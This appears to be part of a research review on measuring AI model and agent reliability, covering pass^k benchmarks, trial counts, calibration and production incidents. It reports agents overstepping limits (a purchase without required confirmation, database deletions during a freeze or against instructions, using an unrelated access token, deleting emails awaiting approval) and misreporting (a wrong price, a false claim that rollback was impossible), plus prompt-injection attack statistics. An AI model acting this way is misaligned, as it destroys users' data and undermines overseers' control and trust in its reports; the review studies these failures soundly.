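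The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but their family pass^4 averaged 85.8%. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. The table compares the scores of these five models and Claude Fable 5.2 with the scores expected under two independence assumptions. The fourth column assumes that all 16 answers in a family are independent and equally likely to be right, so it is single-attempt accuracy to the power of 16. The last column assumes only that results on the four prompts in a family are independent, so it is the average pass^4 of a single prompt, to the power of four.

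| Model | Single attempts | Family pass^4 | If all 16 answers were independent | If the four prompts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% | 90% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65% | 84% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% | 84% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 59% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% | 70% |

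If errors were fully independent, the top five models would average about 60%, far below their actual 85.8%. A model's errors therefore cluster on certain prompts, which it gets wrong repeatedly. But the actual scores are only two to four points above those in the last column, so errors hardly cluster by family. A model that fails one prompt in a family is only slightly more likely than usual to fail the other three. Among the 12 best models, most families with any error had errors on just one prompt.

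Testers learn little from asking a model the same question again, because it will probably do what it did before. They learn much more by varying the question slightly.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of underlying ability, because in almost every family they get at least one of 16 answers right. That is a weak test of ability, since a model that always solves three prompts and never solves the fourth would pass it. GPT-6.2 Astra comes close to this pattern. On single prompts, its pass@4 is 97.9% and its pass^4 is 97.5%, so its results barely change from run to run. It lost points mainly on about a dozen prompts that it nearly always got wrong, so asking again would usually have produced another wrong answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the lowest-scoring model, is erratic by contrast, with a pass@4 of 83.6% and a pass^4 of 52.6%.

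Some variants may also be harder than the researchers intended. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which had 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three combined. If one variant is harder than the rest, a low family score partly reflects that difficulty. A wrong answer key would also lower the score, though an audit by Claude Fable 5.2 flagged only 3% of the wrong answers as possibly right.

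Four people also answered each seed without calculators or other aids. They were right 90.8% of the time on the seeds in the final test, which is lower than the single-attempt accuracy of the 12 best models. They were not asked to answer each prompt repeatedly, so a typical person's family pass^4 is unknown.

### Prompts chosen because models failed them

The scores do not estimate how often models make mistakes in ordinary use, because the researchers selected prompts that cause mistakes. They kept a seed only if at least one of five models answered it wrongly at least once in four tries. Variants had to pass a similar filter with seven models.

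This selection probably distorts the scores less than a similar filter distorted the first results on Humanity's Last Exam, because 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers finished collecting prompts. But new models tend to share older models' weaknesses, so these prompts are probably still harder for them than other simple questions are.

For example, suppose at least one panel model fails on only one in 20 simple questions, and a new model always answers the other 19 correctly. If the new model gets 2.2% of the selected questions wrong, as GPT-6.2 Astra did, its error rate on all simple questions is about 0.1%. The true rate could be higher or lower, and it can't be calculated from the test results.

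In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) describes this as the difference between two purposes of testing. Debug testing is meant to find failures so that developers can fix them, and it rightly favours difficult or suspicious cases. Acceptance testing is meant to establish whether a system is dependable enough for its intended use, so it needs cases that resemble that use. Humanity's First Exam is mostly useful for debugging and for comparing models.

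A count of known faults is a poor substitute for an acceptance test. Zhao cites a 1984 study of nine IBM software products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

### The number of failure-free trials

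The aim of an acceptance test is to establish demonstrated reliability, which is the success rate that the results support under stated conditions and at a stated level of confidence. The simplest plan is to run n trials and accept the system only if all of them succeed. If the system's true success rate is R and the trials are independent, it passes with probability R^n.

To demonstrate a success rate of R at 95% confidence, the tester makes n large enough that a system with a success rate of R or lower would pass at most 5% of the time:

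R^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(R).

For R = 0.99, this gives 298.1, so the test needs 299 trials.

| Success rate to demonstrate | Failure-free trials needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.999% | 299,572 |

Quality engineers use the same formula for manufactured goods and call it the success-run theorem. Jose (2023) gives it for any confidence level C by replacing 0.05 with 1 − C. Medical researchers call a close approximation the rule of three. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(R) is about −(1 − R) when R is near 1, n failure-free trials support a failure rate no higher than about 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that drug-safety specialists apply the rule when a side effect doesn't appear in a trial. If none of 300 patients had it, the risk could still be as high as 1%.

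The 95% describes the test procedure, not the probability that this particular system succeeds at least 99% of the time. That probability also depends on what the tester knew beforehand.

A few repetitions prove little about an agent's reliability on a single case. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes a method for managing companies' agents that uses pass^k with three to five trials per test case when deciding whether to release a new version. By the formula, five successes out of five demonstrate only that the success rate on that case is at least 55%, and an agent with an 87% chance of success would pass all five trials about half the time. The check is still a sensible way to catch erratic behaviour, and many different cases together give stronger evidence about the average success rate.

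A system also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. One with a true success rate of 99.5% would fail the 299-trial test 78% of the time. A tester can allow one failure by planning 473 trials instead, but must decide this in advance. Restarting the test after each failure defeats its purpose, because a system with a success rate of exactly 99% has about a 5% chance of passing a single attempt by luck and about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten.

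When failures do occur, the tester can calculate an upper limit for the failure rate and compare it with the requirement. Zhao gives the example of a customer-support system that a company will accept only if the 95% upper limit on serious failures is below 2.5% of conversations. The measured failure rate is 1.8%, with an upper limit of 2.9%, roughly what 12 failures in 667 conversations would give. The company should not accept the system on this evidence, although its true failure rate may well be below 2.5%. If there had been no failures, 119 conversations would have been enough to meet the requirement.

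Testing for very high reliability soon becomes expensive. In 2024, one τ-bench retail task cost about $0.61 to run, including the simulated customer. At that price, 2,995 trials would cost about $1,800 and 299,572 trials about $183,000. Finding enough suitable tasks is also difficult, since the retail set has only 115.

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of trials needed by testing the riskiest inputs more often. They varied the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems to create about 100,000 versions of each. Three fairly small models answered them, and each model's final answer was the majority vote over several attempts. Failures clustered heavily on certain inputs. In a problem about juggling balls, about 82% of one model's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

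Their method learns which values cause failures, samples those more often, and then corrects for the oversampling. If the test includes 2/7 ten times as often as the full set of problems does, each failure with 2/7 counts as a tenth of a failure. In the best case, this gave an equally precise estimate with 156 times fewer model runs. It also separated models that ordinary tests would have scored as equal, such as two with failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061% on one problem.

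The correction works because the researchers defined the full set of problems and knew how often each value occurred in it. For a deployed agent, someone would first have to estimate how often each kind of request occurs. The estimate also excludes any failures that the sampling misses entirely.

### Related trials

The formula assumes independent trials, and many tests contain fewer of these than total runs. For example, an agent that runs 30 tasks ten times each without failing has 300 successes, which would be enough to demonstrate 99% reliability if the runs were independent. But if the agent always does the same thing on the same task, the repeat runs add no information, and the 30 remaining successes demonstrate only about 90%.

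Most cases lie between these extremes. If a test has n results in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, the average is about as precise as it would be with

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent results. For one agent, *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* gives a ρ of 0.78 between repeated runs of a task. Five runs of each of 87 tasks would then be worth about 106 independent runs instead of 435. Related prompts lose less. In Humanity's First Exam, ρ within a family was 0.09 to 0.20 for the 12 best models, so its 544 prompts are worth roughly 340 to 430 unrelated ones. A tester with a fixed budget should therefore usually prefer new tasks to repetitions, unless the aim is to measure run-to-run variation itself.

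Testers can't estimate ρ from a failure-free test because all the results are the same, so they have to estimate it from earlier tests or assume a cautious value. Trials can also be related in less obvious ways. Zhao notes that requests may share a customer, a set of retrieved documents or a temporary fault in the service, so 2,000 responses may contain much less information than 2,000 independent trials.

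The same problem affects systems that use one agent to check another. If two agents each miss 1% of errors independently, together they miss one in 10,000. But Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so their miss rates can't be multiplied this way. The company would have to test the combined system to demonstrate its reliability.

### Updates after the test

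A test result applies to the system as it was during the test. According to Pan and colleagues, a company that changes the model, prompt, tools or workflow should record the change and retest whatever it may have affected. A company that tested its agent 2,995 times in March can't assume the result still holds after a model update in April, because an update that improves average performance can still cause a failure on a task that used to work.

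Even a change of settings can make a model less reliable. When Kelly and colleagues switched GPT-6.2 Astra from its highest reasoning effort to low effort, single-attempt accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 94.9%, but family pass^4 fell from 92.4% to 74.3%. A company that tested the model at the first setting and then used the second to save money would overestimate its reliability.

Repeating all the tests after every small change would be impractical. Statistical methods can carry over some evidence from an earlier version, but they require an argument that the new version should be at least as reliable. Companies that buy access to a model may not even learn that it has changed. Zhao suggests frequent light monitoring, with a fuller acceptance test after any important change.

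### Tasks that match the intended use

Even thousands of independent trials on an unchanged system demonstrate reliability only for the mix of tasks the tester drew them from. Reliability engineers call this mix the operational profile. It lists the kinds of task a system will face and how often each occurs. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the probability that a model completes the next n tasks without failure when those tasks come from a stated profile. If the tasks are independent, a model that succeeds on 99% of them has only a 37% chance of completing the next 100 without failure.

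Changing the mix of questions can greatly change the success rate. In that work, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If 80% of a user's questions resembled the first set and the rest resembled the second, the success rate would be about 84%. With the proportions reversed, it would be about 62%. A benchmark that mixed the two sets equally would give a score of about 73%, which is wrong for both users.

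Leaving out a kind of task entirely is worse, because reweighting the results can't correct for it. Suppose an airline's agent always fails on group bookings, which make up 5% of real requests, but the test includes none. The agent could pass all 2,995 trials, apparently demonstrating 99.9% reliability, while its real success rate was at most 95%. Past customer requests are a better source of test cases than tasks that developers invent, but they may not include rare requests, and privacy rules may prevent the company from using some of the records.

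The profile should also include how people phrase their requests. Humanity's First Exam showed that a model can solve one version of a question every time and fail another version every time. If testers write every request clearly and customers don't, the test may cover the right tasks and still overestimate the success rate. Zhao therefore recommends estimating how often customers use each wording or format, as well as how often each task occurs. A large set of automatically generated rewordings doesn't provide these estimates, because some may change the task and others may be wordings no customer would use.

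## How unmeasured properties appear in production failures

Suppose a firm accepts 10,000 answers marked 90% confident without reviewing them. It expects 1,000 errors, but if only 75% of the answers are correct, it gets 2,500. How much this matters depends on how much harm an error does, which also determines how confident a system should be before anyone acts on its answer.

Let B be the benefit of a right action and C the cost of a wrong one, both compared with not acting. If p is the chance that the action is right, the expected gain from acting is

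pB − (1 − p)C,

which is positive only if

p > C / (B + C).

If a right answer saves the firm $1 of staff time and a wrong one costs $4 to fix, the firm should accept answers that are more than 80% likely to be right. It therefore accepts 10,000 answers marked 90% and expects to gain 9,000 × $1 − 1,000 × $4 = $5,000. But their actual accuracy is 75%, which is below the threshold, so it loses $2,500. The threshold is correct, but the firm compared it with the stated confidence instead of the accuracy of answers given at that confidence. If an error cost $2, the threshold would be 67%, and the same overconfidence would only reduce the gain from $7,000 to $2,500.

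The confidence threshold for acting rises quickly with the harm a mistake would do. If a wrong deletion does 1,000 times as much harm as a right one does good, an agent should be 99.9% sure before deleting anything, and demonstrating that success rate takes almost 3,000 failure-free trials. Reducing the harm is often easier. If the user can undo a deletion, so that a wrong one does no more harm than a right one does good, the threshold falls to 50%.

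An agent that acts without asking behaves as if its chance of being right were above the threshold. None of the accounts below mentions a stated probability, so the incidents are not evidence of miscalibration in the strict sense. In most of them, the system stated something flatly or acted, and the user had no warning that it might be wrong.

### Answers that nobody checked

Two cases from 2024 involved chatbots that only gave information. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares, and the dispute reached British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal as *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. A New York City government chatbot gave illegal business advice. Pan and colleagues cite the first case and Rabanser and colleagues the second, but neither paper reports how sure the chatbot sounded or how many other people it answered correctly. Both chatbots failed at ordinary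 accuracy, which a test with questions about the airline's fares or the city's laws could have measured.

In another case that Pan and colleagues cite, Deloitte Australia gave the government a report with nonexistent references and a fabricated court quotation, apparently generated by AI. Checking the references would have revealed the problem, so the lack of review explains this failure at least as well as the model's errors do.

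### A purchase without confirmation

In 2025 a Washington Post columnist asked Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, to find the cheapest dozen eggs for delivery. According to the column, which the NZ Herald reprinted, Operator first found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order. It then switched to the delivery service Instacart and, while the columnist was away from the computer, bought a dozen for $13.19. The total with fees and a tip was about $31, but Operator reported $19.68, probably because the checkout screen hid some of the fees.

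Operator was instructed to ask for final confirmation before submitting a purchase, according to a leaked copy of its prompt quoted in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025). The agent broke this rule and also gave a wrong figure without expressing any doubt.

OpenAI had already published two relevant tests in its *Operator System Card* (2025), released the month Operator launched. In the first, OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling expected use. The model made 13 errors, five of them hard to reverse or possibly severe, such as an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. In the second, the version with safeguards faced 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action and asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it.

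Rabanser and colleagues list the egg purchase among incidents that reveal a gap between benchmark performance and real outcomes. But OpenAI had measured the relevant property, which is how often the agent asks for confirmation when it should. The 92% rate means that the agent skips 8% of those confirmations, which implied that failures like this one would happen. The published figure did not measure how many skipped confirmations would lead to an unwanted action.

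In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) repeated the confirmation test on a newer version of Operator. The confirmation rate rose to 94%, and the agent asked for confirmation in every financial transaction. The company doesn't state how many financial transactions it tested. If the 607 tasks were spread evenly over the 20 categories, each category would have about 30, and 30 successes out of 30 would show only that the true rate is at least about 90%, at 95% confidence.

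### A database deleted during a freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out an AI coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling back to an earlier version, but he was able to recover it.

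Breaking the freeze was a failure of compliance, one of the safety properties in the Princeton metrics. The agent's false statement about the rollback is closer to a calibration failure, because the agent could have checked it. The Stack points out that Replit's own introductory guide described a rollback that also reverses database changes. A false statement like the agent's can do more harm than the original mistake if the user believes it and stops trying to recover the data.

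Fortune mentions no earlier test of how often the agent obeyed a freeze. After the incident, Replit's chief executive announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollbacks, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Separating the databases makes this particular deletion much harder, whether or not the model gets better at following instructions.

The agent's explanation that it had panicked is poor evidence of the cause. A language model asked why it did something produces a plausible account, and this agent had just been wrong about the rollback. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, tested a possible cause by rebuilding the situation offline. In one copy, a frozen software project's tests used the live database, so an agent that ran them to check its work erased 1,206 records. In a second copy, the tests used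 a temporary database. Current models erased the live records in about half of the sessions with the first setup and in none of the 15 with the second. Fortune's account doesn't mention a test suite, so Lemkin's data may have been lost in a different way. But the experiment shows that letting tests use the live database is enough to make current models cause this kind of loss.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

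A similar deletion happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when a login credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send a single command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. Nine seconds later the live database was gone, and its backups appeared to be gone too. Crane restored a three-month-old copy while customers were arriving to collect cars that the rental businesses no longer had bookings for.

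The agent expressed no doubt before acting. When asked to explain afterwards, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. If that is accurate, the agent needed to recognise that it didn't know what the command would affect, then check or ask. It had also been told not to run destructive commands unless the user requested them.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The company recovered all the data after Crane had published his account. Users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made in Railway's dashboard, but the older interface the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the older interface. This greatly reduces C in the threshold, so a wrong guess by an agent does much less damage.

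Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token gave full access and that nothing warned him of this. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the design didn't make the right choice obvious. Either way, a token that Crane had created to manage web addresses could delete a database. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* notes that Crane put more weight on these surrounding systems than on the model's decision.

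Existing tests would have revealed little about this risk. According to Crane, Railway's chief executive responded to the deletion with "We have evals for this." Abdelwahab describes continuous tests of Railway's own agent, which holds destructive changes for the user to review. If those were the tests the chief executive meant, they did not cover an outside agent using the older interface. Claude Opus 4.6 did well on the ConfidenceBench questions described earlier, but that test requires a confidence figure with every answer, and this agent did not have to give one before it deleted the volume.

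### Other failures of 2026

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* describes two more cases from 2026 in which the agent lost or misread something basic.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports that OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent, deleted emails belonging to a safety director at Meta's superintelligence group. Wang and colleagues put the number of deleted emails at more than 200. The director had told the agent to wait for approval, and she believes it lost this instruction when it summarized a long conversation to save space. A test with a short inbox might never trigger the summary, so an agent could pass the test every time and still fail on a real mailbox.

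In the other case, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol misread the shorthand for the user's home folder and ran a command that deleted it. For both incidents, the insurance proposal would have the software record which destructive actions the user has approved, so that anyone can later identify an unapproved one. However, according to the proposal, if an agent deletes emails through a general command line, the record may contain only the unapproved command, not the emails it deleted.

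### Counts without a denominator

A growing list of such cases doesn't necessarily mean that agents are becoming less reliable. Wang and colleagues collected incident reports first published between January 2025 and October 2026 and kept 199 in which an agent's own choice caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, about seven times as many per month. But the reports don't include the number of tasks that went well, and if people gave agents ten times as much work per month, the failure rate fell.

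Counting a self-driving car's disengagements, meaning cases in which it left autonomous mode, can be misleading without accounting for the distance driven. Pan and colleagues analysed records of tests in California from December 2017 to November 2019, in which Waymo had 224 disengagements and Zoox had 58. Waymo's cars drove much further, so its rate was 0.083 per 1,000 miles, about a seventh of Zoox's 0.593.

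*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) examines how the choice of what to publish affects an incident list. It catalogues 487 public records from 2022 to September 2026, most of which describe weaknesses that researchers found before anyone was harmed.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in actual use | 110 | 92 |
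| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness reported to the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Of the records, 38% involve real harm, but this share mostly reflects the mix of sources. If researchers had published another 200 harmless demonstrations, the share would have dropped to 27% without any change in how agents behave.

The same problem affects comparisons within the list. Among records in which a generative AI agent acted, 54% of those about fully autonomous systems involve real harm, compared with 8% of those about assistants. This gap isn't strong evidence against autonomy, because most of the assistant records are weaknesses that researchers reported to vendors. Among failures without an attacker, harm occurred in all four of the assistant cases and in 13 of the 16 fully autonomous ones. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells agent-security products,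 say that their registry can't be used to calculate failure rates or rank vendors.

News reports can also give the wrong cause for a failure. Wang and colleagues compared each of 253 incident records with the most detailed source they could find. They corrected 76 records, usually to fix a number, a date or a model's name, and found that two contradicted their sources. In one of those two, a headline said that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

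An incident list is more useful for finding situations that tests leave out. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a security benchmark with 1,054 cases. Every case contains an instruction planted by an attacker, so the benchmark has no counterpart to the registry's 92 failures without such an instruction. Wang and colleagues found a similar mismatch between real incidents and the attacks researchers demonstrate. Of the 72 incidents they classed as causing harm in real use, 62 had no attacker, and the most common causes were acting on the wrong target and having more authority than the task needed. By contrast, 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on products were prompt injections, in which instructions are hidden in text the agent reads. This fits the earlier finding that most safety benchmarks for agents concentrate on outside threats.

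### Rebuilding incidents with a control

A controlled experiment can separate the model's contribution to a failure from that of the permissions and interfaces around it, which a list of incidents can't do. Wang and colleagues extended the method they used for the Replit case to 96 incidents, and AI agents built 108 replications of them. Nearly all the replications had at least one control that kept the task but removed the suspected hazard, such as a shared database. Five current models ran each version three times. Ordinary software checked the final state of the files and records, because agents sometimes misreport what they did.

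The models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% without it. One replication was based on an OpenAI agent's access to government health portals, which the Australian government began investigating in September 2026. In that replication, models used a sign-in saved in the browser to enter a restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions, and in none of the 30 control sessions.

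These results suggest that failures often depend on both the model and its surroundings. The same models did almost no harm when the hazard was absent. They still avoided harm in most sessions when it was present, though some did so more often than others. Removing the hazard is usually a better fix than changing the model, because it protects users of every model.

The table gives the share of sessions that ended in harm. These rates are useful mainly for comparing kinds of hazard. They don't estimate how often agents fail in use, because every replication starts from a situation in which an agent had already failed.

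| Model | No attacker | Instructions planted by an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 20% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29% | 28% |

Developers have worked hard on the problem of planted instructions, and the difference is large for the first three models. But part of it may come from the replications themselves, because four of the prompt-injection cases reproduced only after the researchers restored a detail of how the original product displayed the agent's reply.

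The study reproduced the reported harm in 89% of replications, but the five current models reproduced it in only 57 of 108, or 53%. The rest of the 89% came from older or weaker models and from revised replications. When a different AI model independently rebuilt 11 of the incidents, only six of its versions matched the study's result on whether the harm recurred. The overall contrast with the controls is strong evidence, but the result for any single incident depends partly on which model built the replication.

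Wang and colleagues also tried to prevent the harm by adding a warning after each tool's output. The warning named the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests would erase the live database. Harm fell for all five models, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it fell to 2%. A note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard left harm between 83% and 98%. The models could therefore act safely once they had the relevant fact, but they weren't in the habit of looking for it. The warning is limited as a safeguard because whoever writes it must already know about the hazard, and could often remove the hazard instead.

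Requiring the user's confirmation eliminated the harm in the replications that tested it. But the simulated user approved only actions the task called for, and a real user who approves dozens of requests a day may be less careful. Agents also don't always ask for confirmation, as Operator's 92% showed. A confirmation step that the agent can't skip, such as one built into the delete command, avoids relying on the agent to ask.

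### Test scores and results in use

The most direct way to test whether benchmarks predict deployed performance is to compare the same system's results on a benchmark and in deployment, but such studies are rare for agents. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel (2026) proposes judging a benchmark by its predictive validity, the correlation between agents' rankings on its tasks and their rankings on outside tasks. Patel combined 14 studies based on one benchmark of industrial agents with seven earlier benchmarks, and argues that rankings by average score don't carry over to new settings. Part of the evidence comes from competitions in which the ranking changed between public and hidden tasks. This is only indirect evidence about real use, because hidden tasks are still tests, but a ranking that doesn't carry over to similar hidden tasks is unlikely to carry over to a company's daily work.

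*Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) suggests three reasons why models that score well can still fail in deployment. Models may have seen the test questions in training, testers rarely measure how much answer quality varies, and right-or-wrong marking ignores the size of an error. All three are plausible, and the incidents above fit the third especially well, but the incidents can't show how much each reason contributes.

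Pan and colleagues write that better evidence would require field records linking each failure to the amount of use, the model version, its tools and its permissions. No public collection does this for agents. Until one exists, the best substitutes are human-graded tests on documents from real work.

In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, Rafe and Das (2026) ran such a test on police descriptions of road crashes in Texas. They used Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that chooses among given options and returns a probability for each. Every call used the same version of the model, so an update could not change the results partway through. Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, reports that Rafe and Das found Jev's probabilities were not extreme enough. The calibration slope (the Platt slope described earlier) was 1.63, when it should be 1. If the constant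 was zero, a stated 80% corresponded to an actual rate of about 91%. Recalibration cut the calibration error from 0.023 to 0.007.

On other material, Jev was overconfident rather than underconfident. Islam cites an informal test in which someone asked Jev to predict 400 rolls of a fair die. It chose 1 every time, with an average probability of 83%, and was right 19% of the time. TypeSafe says that all of Jev's answers come with calibrated probabilities, but it used larger models' predictions as its reference. Matching those predictions doesn't show that Jev is right, especially if both models make the same mistakes. Rafe and Das warn that their result may not hold beyond the one state, model version and set of questions they tested.

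### What an operator can check

Calibration varies so much between tasks that a company has to measure it on its own cases. Islam's test, done by the software firm Verne, is a small example, though it used public data rather than messages from Verne's clients. Jev sorted 1,232 banking support messages into 77 categories. It was right 79.5% of the time, and its average confidence was 88.1%.

Jev was overconfident mainly on answers it gave less than 100% confidence. It gave 41% of its answers 100% confidence, and 97.5% of those were right. For the rest, average confidence was about 80% and accuracy about 67%. Only 44% of the answers with confidence between 60% and 70% were right. A firm that needed 80% accuracy could safely accept the answers marked 100%, but if it accepted everything above 60%, it would include this last group, most of which were wrong.

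Islam recommends choosing the threshold from accuracy measured on labelled cases rather than from the model's confidence scale. With a target of 95% accuracy among accepted answers, 58% to 60% of the messages could skip human review. That would still leave about 36 errors among roughly 730 accepted messages. Temperature scaling fitted on 50 labelled messages reduced the typical expected calibration error (ECE) on the remaining messages from 0.092 to 0.059, and using 400 labels hardly helped further.

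In 6.2% of messages, Jev gave the right category a probability of exactly zero. These cases made up almost a third of its mistakes, and neither recalibrating Jev nor falling back to its second choice could have recovered the right answer.

Once a system is in use, the most important figure is the error rate among accepted answers, which is also the easiest to miss. Staff normally see only the cases the system refers to them, and customers don't report errors they haven't noticed. The company therefore has to check a random sample of the answers it accepted. For the firm with 10,000 answers marked 90% confident, checking 100 would have been enough to expose the problem. If the accuracy really were 90%, only about one in 75,000 such samples would contain 25 or more errors.

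Smaller changes are much harder to detect. If a model update raised the error rate among accepted answers from 5% to 8%, the company would need about 1,060 checked answers from before the update and another 1,060 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change with a standard statistical test. Pan and colleagues suggest also watching signals that need fewer labels, such as changes in the incoming requests and how often the system declines or staff overrule it. These signals can show that something has changed, but they can also look reassuring when the system has become worse. For example, if a new version states 95% confidence where the old one stated 85%, but is no more accurate, more answers pass the threshold and fewer reach a person.

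The amount of checking needed depends on whether a person reviews the work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working on its own. In the threshold formula, a reviewer who catches most mistakes reduces C. Removing the reviewer raises C again, so an accuracy that was sufficient during a supervised trial may be too low afterwards.

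Agents that change records or spend money may not give a confidence figure to check. Pan and colleagues recommend sending every such action through a separate control that the agent can't disable, and recording how many unsafe actions it blocks, how many get through and how long the company takes to notice them. The company should also log the total number of tasks or tool calls, so it can calculate failure rates and compare them before and after an update.

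Even with these records, an apparent improvement may be due to chance, because failures often come in bursts. In the California data, Waymo's disengagements per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but the decline was no longer distinguishable from zero after Pan and colleagues accounted for the uneven spread of events between months.
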